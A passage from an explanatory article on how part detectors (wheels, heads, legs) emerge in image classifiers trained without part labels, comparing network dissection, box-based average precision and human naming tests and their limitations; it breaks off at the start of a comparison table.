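# Object-part detectors that emerge in vision models trained without part labels

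## What is a part detector, and what does training without part labels mean?

A part detector is a component of an image-processing neural network that becomes active where an image shows a particular part of an object, such as a wheel, a head or a wing. Engineers can produce one deliberately by training a network on photographs in which people have outlined every wheel. Part detectors also appear in networks trained without such outlines. Researchers call this emergence, meaning that a network develops a detector for something the training signal did not identify. They study it to learn how a network does its task, and whether a network trained only to classify or generate whole images divides objects into the same parts as people do.

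A simple example is unit 246 of an object-recognition network, which responds to bicycle wheels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows it in its opening figure, taken from *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016). Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues worked mainly with a version of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet classification contest in 2012. It first learned to sort photographs into 1000 object classes, and was then trained further with boxes that people had drawn around whole objects. Nobody outlined wheels for it at either stage.

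### Units, feature maps and receptive fields

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, which are blocks of weights learned in training, across its input. At every position, the layer multiplies each filter's weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The results for one filter form a new grid called a feature map, whose entries are activation values. A unit is one channel of the layer, meaning one filter and its feature map. A unit "fires" where its activation values are high. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units, and each layer after the first takes the previous layer's feature maps as input. Three further layers turn the last feature maps into a score for every class.

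The receptive field of an activation value is the region of the image that can influence it, and it grows with depth. Suppose each value on a map depends on a square of the image *r* pixels wide, and neighbouring values correspond to points *j* pixels apart. A filter *k* entries wide applied to that map then depends on a square *r* + (*k* − 1) × *j* pixels wide. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time. The pooling step that follows keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which widens the field to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. Pooling also moves two entries at a time, which doubles the spacing to 8 pixels. The second layer's filters are 5 entries wide, so they have a field 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels wide. After the fifth layer and its pooling, the field is 195 pixels wide, which covers most of the image's width of about 224 pixels.

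These are upper limits, since a pixel that can influence a unit may have little effect on it. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured the region that affects each unit in practice. They took the images that activated the unit most, covered a small patch at about 5000 positions in each image, and recorded where this changed the activation. They did this for two networks of the same design, one trained on scenes and one on objects.

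| Stage | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, after pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Layer 2, after pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Layer 3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Layer 4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Layer 5, after pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

A unit in the first layer depends on a patch of the image only large enough to contain an edge or a spot of colour. A unit in the fifth layer typically depends on a region about a third as wide as the image, which is a plausible size for a wheel on a bicycle that fills the frame.

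### What the training signal contains

Training adjusts the network's filters to reduce the error between its output and a target, called the training signal. The networks in this literature differ mostly in that signal.

An object-class label is a single name for a whole photograph. ImageNet, the usual source of these labels, has about 1.28 million photographs in 1000 classes. The label "mountain bike" does not indicate where the bicycle is or that it has wheels. An object bounding box adds the location. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues observe that it also helps indirectly with parts, because once the software has cropped every object to its box and rescaled it, the same part tends to appear in the same place at a similar size.

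A scene-class label names a kind of place but not the objects in it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a network trained on Places365, a collection of 1.8 million photographs in 365 scene classes. Several classes relate to aviation, such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but no label names an aeroplane, and the scenes do not always contain one. Even so, unit 150 of the network came to locate aeroplanes.

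Other networks train without any labels of this kind. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator, which turns random numbers into an image, with a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real photographs. The generator learns only from how well its images pass as real. People still choose the photographs, and that choice is a weak label. The generators that Bau and colleagues examined had each trained only on kitchens or only on the outsides of churches. In self-supervised training, the network solves a puzzle made from the data, which also supplies the correct answer. The self-supervised networks in *Network Dissection* had learned, for example, to reassemble scrambled pieces of an image, restore colour to a grey photograph, put video frames in order, or predict the sound that went with a frame.

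None of these signals marks where a part lies on an object, though a few of ImageNet's class labels do name parts. The class list on ImageNet's *browse synsets* page includes "car wheel", "car mirror", "disk brake", "radiator grille" and "wing". *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) gives wing and aeroplane as an example of one class that is part of another, and Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, make the same complaint about car wheels and the many classes of vehicle. An average ImageNet class has nearly 1300 photographs, so a network trained on the full set sees many images labelled "car wheel".

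Unit 246's detection of bicycle wheels is less surprising in a network with a class for car wheels. But that class gives only limited help, because its label applies to the whole photograph and doesn't mark where the wheel is. If the network answers "car wheel" for a photograph labelled "sports car", that counts as an error even though the wheels are in plain view. Animals give clearer cases, because ImageNet has no class for a leg, a torso or an animal's head.

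### What counts as a part

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues define semantic parts as regions of an object that people can interpret, such as a wheel or a leg. This definition depends on human vocabulary, so researchers need a list of terms before they can say what a unit responds to. The list in *Network Dissection* has 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. A material is what a surface is made of, such as wood, and a texture is a repeating pattern, such as a chequerboard.

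These categories can overlap in an image. A black pixel on the front leg of a cat carries the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". A unit that fires there could be responding to any of the three, and only other images, such as white cats or black dogs, can show which. Sometimes the evidence leaves room for dispute. A façade full of windows also has a chequered texture, and Bau and colleagues report a unit in the fourth layer of a scene network that human annotators called a window detector but the automatic comparison matched best with that texture.

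What counts as a part or an object also depends on the task. A wheel is part of a car, but ImageNet labels it as an object, and Zhou and colleagues treat whole objects as parts of a scene. A count of part detectors is therefore hard to interpret without the list of parts used.

A semantic part is harder to distinguish from an arbitrary patch, which is a region that helps the network do its task but has no name. Zhou and colleagues warn that the eyes, nose and mouth are functional parts of a face that happen to have names, and that recognition may depend on other parts. They add that many ways of dividing up an object could support recognition about equally well. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found units that respond to arbitrary patches. One fires on a bird's wing together with its tail, others on the bottom of a bicycle wheel, and others on a region that is half part and half background.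 Such units do not detect a semantic part, even when the network relies heavily on them.

### Present, responding, used

"The network has learned about wheels" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another.

It can mean that information about wheels is present in a layer, so that someone with all the layer's activation values could work out whether the image contains a wheel. In a generator this is trivially true of anything visible in the output. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, point out that the later layers compute the whole image from one layer's values, so those values must contain whatever the image shows. The open question is how the layer encodes it. A classifier can discard information from one layer to the next, so we need evidence that the information is present. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and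 Understanding Convolutional Networks*, took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same feature in each, such as the left eye, and compared how the layer's values changed from dog to dog. On their score, where lower means more consistent, covering an eye or the nose gave 0.067 to 0.079 in layer 5, against 0.107 for random regions of the dog. In layer 7 the difference nearly disappeared. Five dogs is a very small sample, and because the score pools the whole layer, it would be the same whether one unit responded to eyes or fifty units each contributed a little.

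A unit responds to a part if, over many images, its activation values are high on the part and low elsewhere. Researchers need images with part labels to check this. "Without part labels" describes only how the network was trained, since the labels are used afterwards to test its units. The word "detector" needs some care with image generators, because their units act before there is an image to detect anything in. Bau and colleagues make this point about a unit that matches lampshades, which is part of the computation that draws them.

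Neither claim establishes that the network uses the unit. For example, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and recorded, at each position, the activity of the layer 5 feature map that had responded most strongly and the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The strongest map responded to lettering on the car, but the probability depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to people's faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on the dog.

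The grey square shows which region of the image matters, but many units respond to any one region, so testing a unit requires changing the unit itself. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set a unit's whole feature map to zero, which is called ablation, and recorded how far the score for the object class fell. In a generator, one can also force the unit to a high value, which is called insertion, and see whether the part appears in the picture.

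### Where the idea came from

Researchers first noticed part detectors by inspecting images. To find what in an image had caused a given activation, Zeiler and Fergus set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards, layer by layer, to produce a pattern of pixels. For each feature map, they displayed the patterns for the nine strongest activations next to the photographs that had produced them. Maps in layer 2 responded to corners and to edges between colours, and maps in layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Maps in layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and maps in layer 5 to whole objects such as keyboards. One map's photographs seemed to have nothing in common until the pixel patterns picked out the grass in the background.

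Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the class scores at the network's output. They computed artificial images that gave a chosen class a high score and, for real photographs, maps of the pixels whose change would alter the class score most. Although the network was trained only on class labels, the maps located objects well enough to be used in an entry to the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, which had an error of 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%. Later authors cite this work as early evidence that parts emerge, but the evidence is weak because the work deals with whole classes and influential pixels and does not examine single units.

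Zhou and colleagues then showed crowd workers the 60 image regions that activated a unit most strongly. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six categories, ranging from simple colours to scenes, with object parts in between. In a network trained only to classify scenes, many units in the top convolutional layer responded to objects, including 15 to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps. Their explanation was that scenes consist of objects, so detecting objects helps a network tell scenes apart. To support this, they removed pieces of correctly classified photographs for as long as the network still gave the right answer. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom photographs. The same reasoning suggests that detecting object parts would help a network tell objects apart.

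No one had yet measured how far it does. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, names subjective interpretation as a major limitation of the visual approach, because the people judging the pictures usually developed the method. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had already objected that the early reports of parts rested mostly on casual inspection of a few images. A unit's nine strongest activations may all fall on birds' legs while thousands of slightly weaker ones fall on twigs and fence posts, and a display of the top nine would look the same as it would for a unit that detects only birds' legs.

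## How is a unit matched to a part?

To show that a unit responds to birds' legs and not also to twigs, researchers have to compare its activations with the positions of legs across many images. They have three main methods. Network dissection measures how much the area where a unit fires overlaps with the pixels labeled as a part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues turn the unit's activation peaks into boxes and score these like an object detector's output. In the oldest method, people look at the images that activate a unit most and name what they have in common. A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the number of part detectors found in a network depends on the method.

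### Overlap with labelled pixels

Bau and colleagues published network dissection in 2017. For each unit, it takes five steps:

1. Run every image in a labelled collection through the network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Find the activation value that only 0.5% of the unit's values exceed, counting every position in every image. This is the unit's threshold.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image's label map, using weighted averages of neighbouring values to fill the gaps.
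4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels are the unit's firing area.
5. Compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the firing area with each concept, and accept a match if it exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.

If *M* is the firing area in an image and *L* is the region labelled with the concept, the score is

IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| ÷ Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

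where both sums run over images. Because the addition comes before the division, a close-up of a wheel counts for more than a distant one. The sums include only images with at least one label from the concept's category. Many photographs in the collection have no part labels at all, and a unit that fired on a wheel in one of them would otherwise lose credit for a correct response.

Each unit needs its own threshold because a value that is routine for one unit may be exceptional for another. A threshold of 0.5% is strict. AlexNet's fifth layer produces 13-by-13 feature maps, so 0.5% amounts to less than one position per image on average. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the percentage from 0.25% to 4%. They identified fewer objects with a stricter threshold, and more units matched general concepts such as colours and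 textures with a looser one. At loose thresholds, for example, "brown" was the best match for both a unit that responded to paintings and a unit that responded to horses. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues set the threshold at the top 1%.

### What a score of 0.04 means

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained. Bau and colleagues reported that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. That supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show how well a unit with a score of 0.04 detects a part.

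An illustrative calculation helps here. Suppose that wheels cover 1% of the pixels, that a unit fires on 0.5% of them, and that a share *p* of this firing area lies on wheels. The overlap is then 0.5*p*% of all pixels, and

IoU = 0.5*p* ÷ (1.5 − 0.5*p*)

The IoU passes 0.04 once *p* reaches about 11.5%, so a unit can count as a wheel detector even if 88% of its firing area lies on other things. A unit that fired at random would have only 1% of its firing area on wheels and an IoU of about 0.003. A score of 0.04 is therefore evidence that a unit is associated with wheels, but not that it fires only on them.

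The fixed firing area also limits the score. Even if the unit in this example fired only on wheels, it could cover at most half of their area, so its IoU could not exceed 0.5. The limit is lower for larger parts. The table below extends the example, again with illustrative numbers.

| Part's share of all pixels | Highest possible IoU (0.5% firing) | Share of firing area needed on the part (0.5% firing) | Highest possible IoU (1% firing) | Share of firing area needed on the part (1% firing) |
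|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 4.6% | 0.10 | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 11.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 0.20 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 20% | 0.025 | cannot pass | 0.05 | 81% |

At the 0.5% threshold, no unit can count as a detector for a part that covers 12.5% or more of the pixels, however reliably it fires there. In practice this limit is approximate. The threshold is calculated from the whole collection, but the score uses only the images with labels of the right category, and a unit may fire on more than 0.5% of the pixels in those images.

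The ceiling can change a unit's label. Suppose that bicycles cover 5% of the pixels and that their wheels, the only ones in the collection, cover 1%. A unit that fires only on bicycles has an IoU of 0.10 with "bicycle", the highest score it can get. If 30% of its firing area lies on the wheels, its IoU with "wheel" is 0.11. Network dissection would then label it a wheel detector, although 70% of its firing area lies on frames, saddles and other bicycle parts.

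### The list of parts

The labels in the 2017 study come from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. Its 234 part classes come from ADE, which consists of scenes, and PASCAL-Part, which adds outlines of parts to photographs from an object-recognition benchmark. Each part class has at least 10 images, and the average is 854.

Bau and colleagues merged labels until each one corresponded to an English word, and dropped positions such as "left" and "top". The legs of cats, dogs and horses therefore all count as "leg". This lowers the score of a specialised unit, such as one that fires only on cats' legs, because other animals' legs add to the area that it misses.

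For the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues replaced the human labels with the output of a segmentation network, a program that assigns concepts to the pixels of an image. This also let them dissect image generators, whose pictures nobody had labelled. To identify more units that specialise in a portion of an object, they divided the box around each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, and made each half its own class. With four halves for each of the 335 object classes, 1,340 of the study's 1,452 part classes (92%) are halves rather than semantic parts. A unit that matches the top half of a chair might respond to the backrest, but the label alone doesn't establish this. Because the part classes include these halves, the study's counts of part detectors are not comparable with those from 2017.

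The segmentation network also locates parts only roughly. Its mean IoU with human labels is 28.8% for parts, so a unit whose firing area matched the human outlines exactly would score only about 0.29 on average against the network's labels.

Zhou and colleagues list five possible biases of network dissection. First, the method cannot match a unit to a concept that Broden lacks, including concepts that are hard to name, such as the corner of a room. Second, it may miss a unit that is more specific than any label. A unit that fires only on the legs of wooden stools would have a low IoU with "chair". Third, it tests units one at a time, so it overlooks groups of units that represent a concept jointly. Fourth, a unit's response may be off-centre in its receptive field, which shifts the enlarged map by a few pixels. Fifth, they measure a network's interpretability by the number of different concepts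 its units match, which may favour large networks.

### Peaks turned into boxes

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had already dealt with off-centre responses and groups of units in 2016. To make parts as likely as possible to emerge, they tested the network on photographs from its own training set, cropped to the object, and looked for horse heads only in pictures of horses.

Their labels came only from PASCAL-Part, and they drew a box around each outlined part. They merged labels that differed only in position, such as the front-left and back-left wheels of a car, and combined the upper and lower arm into one part. They also removed parts that were tiny, such as eyebrows, or had 10 or fewer examples. This left 105 parts of 16 object classes, with "horse head" and "cow head" as separate entries. A few entries are not parts in the ordinary sense, such as "bus left side", which is a viewpoint,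 and "bottle body", which is nearly the whole bottle.

Each local peak in a feature map, however weak, becomes a candidate detection, with its activation value as the confidence score. The initial box is the receptive field, which is 163 pixels wide for an activation in layer 5. This is usually far too large for the part. For example, a wheel 70 pixels across inside such a box gives an IoU of only 70² ÷ 163² = 0.18.

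A regressor, a small model that predicts numbers, then corrects the box. Its 11 inputs are the two coordinates of the receptive field's centre and the nine activation values in the 3-by-3 neighbourhood of the peak. It uses weighted sums of these to predict how far to move the centre in each direction and how wide and high to make the box. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues trained a separate regressor for each pair of unit and part, using the activations whose centres fell inside a labelled box and giving more weight to the stronger ones. They reasoned that a unit that always fires at the same place relative to a part, such as the bottom of a wheel, should count as detecting the part.

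Next, the software deletes duplicate boxes and ranks the rest by activation. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled box is at least 0.4, so a box of the right size can be off to one side by up to 43% of its width and still count. This threshold is not comparable with the 0.04 used in network dissection, because network dissection compares a unit's firing area with all the labelled pixels in a collection at once.

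The final score is average precision (AP), which combines precision, the share of boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of labelled parts that the boxes find. Suppose the photographs contain four wheels, and a unit's four boxes, from strongest to weakest, are right, right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 at the first wheel found, 1 at the second and ¾ at the third, and the missed wheel counts as 0. The average of these four values is 0.69, or an AP of 69 out of 100. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues say that a part emerges if the AP exceeds 30, which they describe as a generous threshold.

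The regressor raised the mean AP of the best layer 5 unit for each part from 6.1 to 19.0. Much of that gain is fair, because a unit's receptive field is a poor guide to a part's outline. But some of it may come from the regressor rather than the unit. First-layer units respond to patches 11 pixels wide, yet the best one had an AP of 48.7 for horse torsos with the regressor and zero without it. A torso fills much of a photograph cropped to a horse, so the position of almost any edge may be enough to predict a passable box. The best layer 5 unit did only moderately better on torsos, with an AP of 65.2. The scores for bicycle wheels, 14.2 in the first layer and 57.1 in the fifth, are much better evidence that a fifth-layer unit responds to the part itself. The box method therefore tends to inflate the scores of large parts, while the ceiling on IoU in network dissection lowers them.

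A single unit may respond to only some of the ways a part can look, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also scored sets of units by pooling their boxes. Layer 5 has 256 units and 2²⁵⁶ possible sets, too many to test, so they searched with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 random sets of about five units each, measures the AP of every set, and forms new sets by mixing the better ones and adding random changes. After 100 rounds, the best sets in layer 5 had a mean AP of 24.2. Sets of the same size built from the individually best units averaged only 18.8, because those units often respond to the same view of a part. Ten runs of the search for car wheels gave nearly identical scores. However, the search selects sets by AP, which is also used to decide whether a part has emerged, so it favours a positive result.

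### People name what the images share

A person can recognise a part that is not labelled in any dataset, such as a car's door handle. Zhou and colleagues therefore had crowd workers describe each unit in their own words. To catch careless answers, they added three images that did not activate the unit, which workers had to reject before submitting. A unit's precision was the share of its 60 images that fitted the worker's description, and Zhou and colleagues analysed only units with a precision above 75%.

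Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues judged each of 256 units separately for each of 16 object classes. They showed an annotator the ten photographs of the class that activated the unit most, darkened except where the unit fired. If the bright areas covered the same thing in at least seven photographs, the annotator named it and classified it as a semantic part, background or something else. Two experts divided the classes between them and gave the same type of answer in 79% of the cases they both judged.

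This test is easier to pass than the AP test. In the same layer of the same network, 59 of the 105 parts passed it, while 34 passed the AP test. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues explain that annotators see only ten strong activations per class, while AP counts every instance of a part and every false alarm, and also requires an accurate position.

People can also check the labels that network dissection assigns. Zhou and colleagues showed raters 15 image patches for a unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them, without revealing whether the phrase came from a person or the software. For part units in the fifth layer of a scene network, raters accepted 88% of the human phrases and 75% of the automatic labels. There were only 16 such units, and the raters too saw only the patches that activated each unit most strongly.

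Judging a label properly also requires knowing how often the part appears without activating the unit. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people check every image in a collection for a single label would cost about $600. They reduced the cost about 150-fold by showing people the most informative images and combining their answers statistically. They found that raters gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare parts. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a wheel, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others.

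### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 scores can identify the right label for a unit. In one example, a unit fires on pets, and the collection contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Someone who looks only at the images that activate the unit sees dogs and a cat, so "animal", which is too broad, fits as well as "pet". Measuring only the share of a concept's images that activate the unit gives "dog", which is too narrow, the same perfect score as "pet". IoU correctly ranks "pet" highest, with a score of 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

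Two sanity checks tested whether a score penalizes labels that are too narrow or too broad. The first randomly deleted half of the occurrences of a unit's correct label, which makes the concept too narrow. The second added random occurrences until there were twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases, and to pass each check it had to fall for more than 90% of units. IoU fell for 94% of units after the deletions and for nearly 100% after the additions. The score that uses only strongly activating images never fell after the additions. Only five of the 18 scores passed both checks: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because they cannot handle concepts that are rare in the data, as most parts are.

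IoU did less well in a second test, on units whose correct label is known, such as those in a classifier's output layer. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. IoU got 0.81, behind correlation at 0.88, cosine similarity at 0.87 and the area under the precision-recall curve at 0.84. They think IoU did worse because it reduces each activation to "fires" or "does not fire", which discards information, and because no single threshold suits every unit. They also warn that hidden units may behave differently from output units, and that passing the sanity checks is necessary but not sufficient for a scoring method to be good. Neither test examined the cut-off of 0.04.

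*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) describes a unit in a scene network whose IoU with "ocean" was 0, even though photographs of the ocean were among the nine images that activated it most. The paper instead measures how well a unit's activation separates images that contain a concept from images that do not. This measure would count the unit's response to "ocean", but Oikarinen and colleagues found that such a score often does not fall when they delete half of a concept's labels. IoU is still commonly used. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) treats it as the established measure and breaks it into components to analyse how a unit's activations align with a concept.

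A label may also depend on which images are in the collection. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) drew 100 random samples from a collection and labelled units of an ImageNet classifier using each one separately. Labels from network dissection changed less than those from CLIP-Dissect, a method that matches units to words without using pixel labels. Yan and colleagues suggest that location information makes the labels more stable.

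They also derived a limit on the sampling error of IoU, which depends on the number *n* of images in which the unit fires or the concept appears. With 95% probability, the measured score is within √(ln 40 / (2*n*)) of the true one. For 1,000 such images this is 0.043, slightly more than the cut-off of 0.04. It grows to 0.073 for a search over all 1,197 concepts in Broden. These are worst-case figures that treat each image as a single yes-or-no observation, while network dissection compares pixels, so the typical error is probably smaller. But for part classes with only a few dozen images, a score just above 0.04 is weak evidence that the unit detects the part.

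## How many parts do image classifiers learn to detect?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found detectors for 34 of 105 labelled parts, about a third, in a version of AlexNet. They call this a modest number, given how much their test favoured the network. Other counts range from 22 to 88 parts. Much of this variation comes from how researchers count, since the same layer of the same network can give 34, 59 or 88.

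### The 34 parts

The test made detection easier by using familiar, cropped photographs, corrected boxes and the best combination of units for each part. A part counted as detected if its combination reached an average precision (AP) of 30 in layer 5, the last convolutional layer. For wheels, a combination could reach 30 by finding 30% of them with no false alarms, or by finding all of them with seven false alarms for every three correct boxes.

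Scores in layer 5 vary widely between parts:

| Part | AP of best single unit | AP of best combination | Units in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 81.0 | 87.3 | 25 |
| Horse torso | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| Bicycle wheel | 57.1 | 63.2 | 16 |
| Person's head | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Person's hair | 30.6 | 30.6 | 1 |
| Horse head | 16.1 | 27.7 | 22 |
| Horse ear | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4 |
| Cat eye | 4.3 | 5.6 | 4 |
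| Person's foot | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6 |

The total depends on the cut-off score. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues list individual scores for 27 of the parts. Of these, 10 pass at the cut-off of 30, but 12 would pass at 25 and only 6 at 50. At 30, a person's hair only just passes and a horse's head only just fails.

Some large parts may pass mainly because of the regressor. Even first-layer units exceed an AP of 30 for three of those ten parts (bottle bodies and the torsos of cows and horses), and the best first-layer unit reaches 73.0 for bottle bodies.

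Without the regressor, single units in layer 5 detect only large parts, such as birds' torsos, and their mean AP is just 6.1. This score understates how well units detect small parts, because the uncorrected boxes can't fit a cat's ear even if a unit fires reliably on ears. The true level of part detection is probably between the scores with and without the regressor.

The final scores also call for caution because they come from the same photographs used to fit the regressors and search for combinations. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a unit's label on different images from those that produced it, since the label may otherwise fit only those images. The risk is greatest for rare parts, because a part needed only 11 labelled examples to stay on the list and each of the regressor's four predictions has 11 adjustable weights. The regressor may therefore have partly memorised where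 the parts were in those few examples.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also used a more lenient criterion, under which a combination covers a part if it detects more than half of the part's labelled examples, regardless of false alarms. By this criterion, the network covers 71 of the 105 parts. For car doors, bicycle wheels and dogs' heads, the combinations detected as many as 80% of the examples.

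False alarms matter a great deal here because even weak peaks produce boxes. The combinations in layer 5 have about 19 units on average. If each unit had four peaks in a photograph of a cat, the software would start with 76 boxes for two eyes. At least 37 parts pass the coverage test but fail the AP test, which means their units often fire on the part but also on many other things. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues describe such combinations as weak part detectors.

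The count of 34 applies to a network trained with boxes around whole objects. To compare it with other networks, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used the mean AP of the best combinations in the last convolutional layer. This was 24.2 for the original network and 23.2 for an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet's class labels, so most of the network's ability to detect parts did not depend on the boxes. An AlexNet trained on scene classes had a mean of 18.1. VGG-16, a deeper classifier with 13 convolutional layers, did slightly better than AlexNet with the boxes (26.1) and slightly worse without them (22.1).

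### Parts that people could name

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used their naming test to measure what share of the units respond to any part a person can name, including parts missing from PASCAL-Part. The test had 4,096 questions, each about the ten photographs of one object class that activated a unit most strongly.

For an average class, 7% of the units (about 18) responded to a semantic part and 3% to background, such as grass or road. Another 10% responded to something else, most often a colour or texture. The annotators saw no common theme for 78% of the units.

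A unit that responds to dogs' faces will also have ten photographs of cars that activate it most strongly, and these may have nothing in common. The 78% figure therefore doesn't show that 78% of the network's units are meaningless. Zhou and colleagues showed people the image patches that most strongly activated a unit across a whole collection, instead of one class at a time. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, people agreed on a valid description for 194 of the 256 units. Of these, 114 responded to objects and 16 to parts.

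The 7% figure is also an average over classes, not the share of the network's units that detect parts. That share would be 7% if the same 18 units responded to parts in every class, and could be far higher if each class had its own units. The actual share is in between, because some units respond to wheels or legs on several kinds of object, and one responds to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats.

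Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call the annotators' 79% agreement high. But most answers were "no", so two annotators answering at random with the average frequencies above would have agreed about 62% of the time. The actual agreement is clearly better than that, but the annotators still disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, which is a lot when only 7% of the answers are "semantic part".

Besides the 59 labelled parts that pass this test, the annotators named 29 that PASCAL-Part lacks, including a bicycle's spokes, a car's grille, a train's headlight and a horse's forehead. That makes 88 parts in total, or between five and six per class, with roughly three units for each part. The 29 can't be expressed as a share because the annotators could name anything they recognised, and they counted even the soil in a plant pot as a part.

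Nine of the 29 parts belong to two objects, the bicycle and the bottle. The four new bottle parts (base, neck, shoulder and the rim called the finish) all lie within the region that PASCAL-Part labels "bottle body". Whether the network has one detector there or four depends on how finely the labels divide the bottle. *DisParQ* (2026) has the same problem. It presents a method for finding part concepts without part labels and tests it on PartImageNet, which labels a whole head as one part, so concepts that consistently pick out smaller regions of the head count as errors.

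Only 24 parts pass both the AP test and the naming test. Another 35 pass only the naming test, 10 pass only the AP test, and 36 pass neither. Most of the 10 are questionable as parts. Four are vehicle viewpoints, and four are animal torsos, for which the annotators preferred narrower names such as "belly". The other two are the bottle's body and the aeroplane's stern. It is unclear why the stern passes the AP test, because Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report an AP of only 24.4 for its best combination in layer 5, which is below their cut-off.

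### Why the ten strongest images flatter a unit

Because the naming test ignores weaker responses, a poor detector can pass it. Consider a unit tested on 500 photographs of horses, each with one head. Its ten strongest boxes are all on heads, but only one in five of the boxes after those is, until the unit has found every head. An annotator who sees the top ten would call it a perfect head detector, but its AP would be about 23, too low to pass the AP test.

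A part counts as detected if just one of 256 units passes the test, so researchers effectively pick the best of 256 sets of ten photographs. With so many units, a few may look consistent across ten photographs by luck, particularly for parts that are large and always in view.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the units of a scene-trained AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units, and looked for the mixture that best matched each concept. The images that most strongly activated the best "head" mixture looked highly consistent, but over the whole collection, the mixture's IoU with heads was lower than that of the best single unit.

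The most direct evidence comes from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). The study measured how well people can predict a unit's behaviour from images that activate it strongly or weakly. Each participant saw nine images of each kind, then chose which of two new images activated the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

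When the two new images were also extreme cases, people chose correctly about 80% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two networks with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units people predicted best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they predicted best in the harder versions.

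The 99th percentile is still a very strong activation, but in a collection the size of ImageNet's training set, about 12,800 images would lie above it, and ten images are a tiny sample of these. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate cluster at the top. They checked this because a unit could respond to one thing at its strongest and to something quite different just below that, in which case the harder test would be unfair.

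Their experiment covers all kinds of units and whole images, so it doesn't give an error rate for part detectors. It does suggest that the figures of 59 and 88 describe what units respond to most strongly, and that many of these units would be unreliable detectors over a full range of images.

### Parts and objects in a scene classifier

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues applied network dissection to a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 object concepts, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These counts are of distinct concepts, some of which, such as "head", matched more than one unit.

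It is tempting to set the 22 parts beside the 34 in AlexNet and conclude that the deeper network learned fewer. But the two counts differ in almost every respect:

| Test | What the network learned from | Photographs in the test | What can match a part | Parts found |
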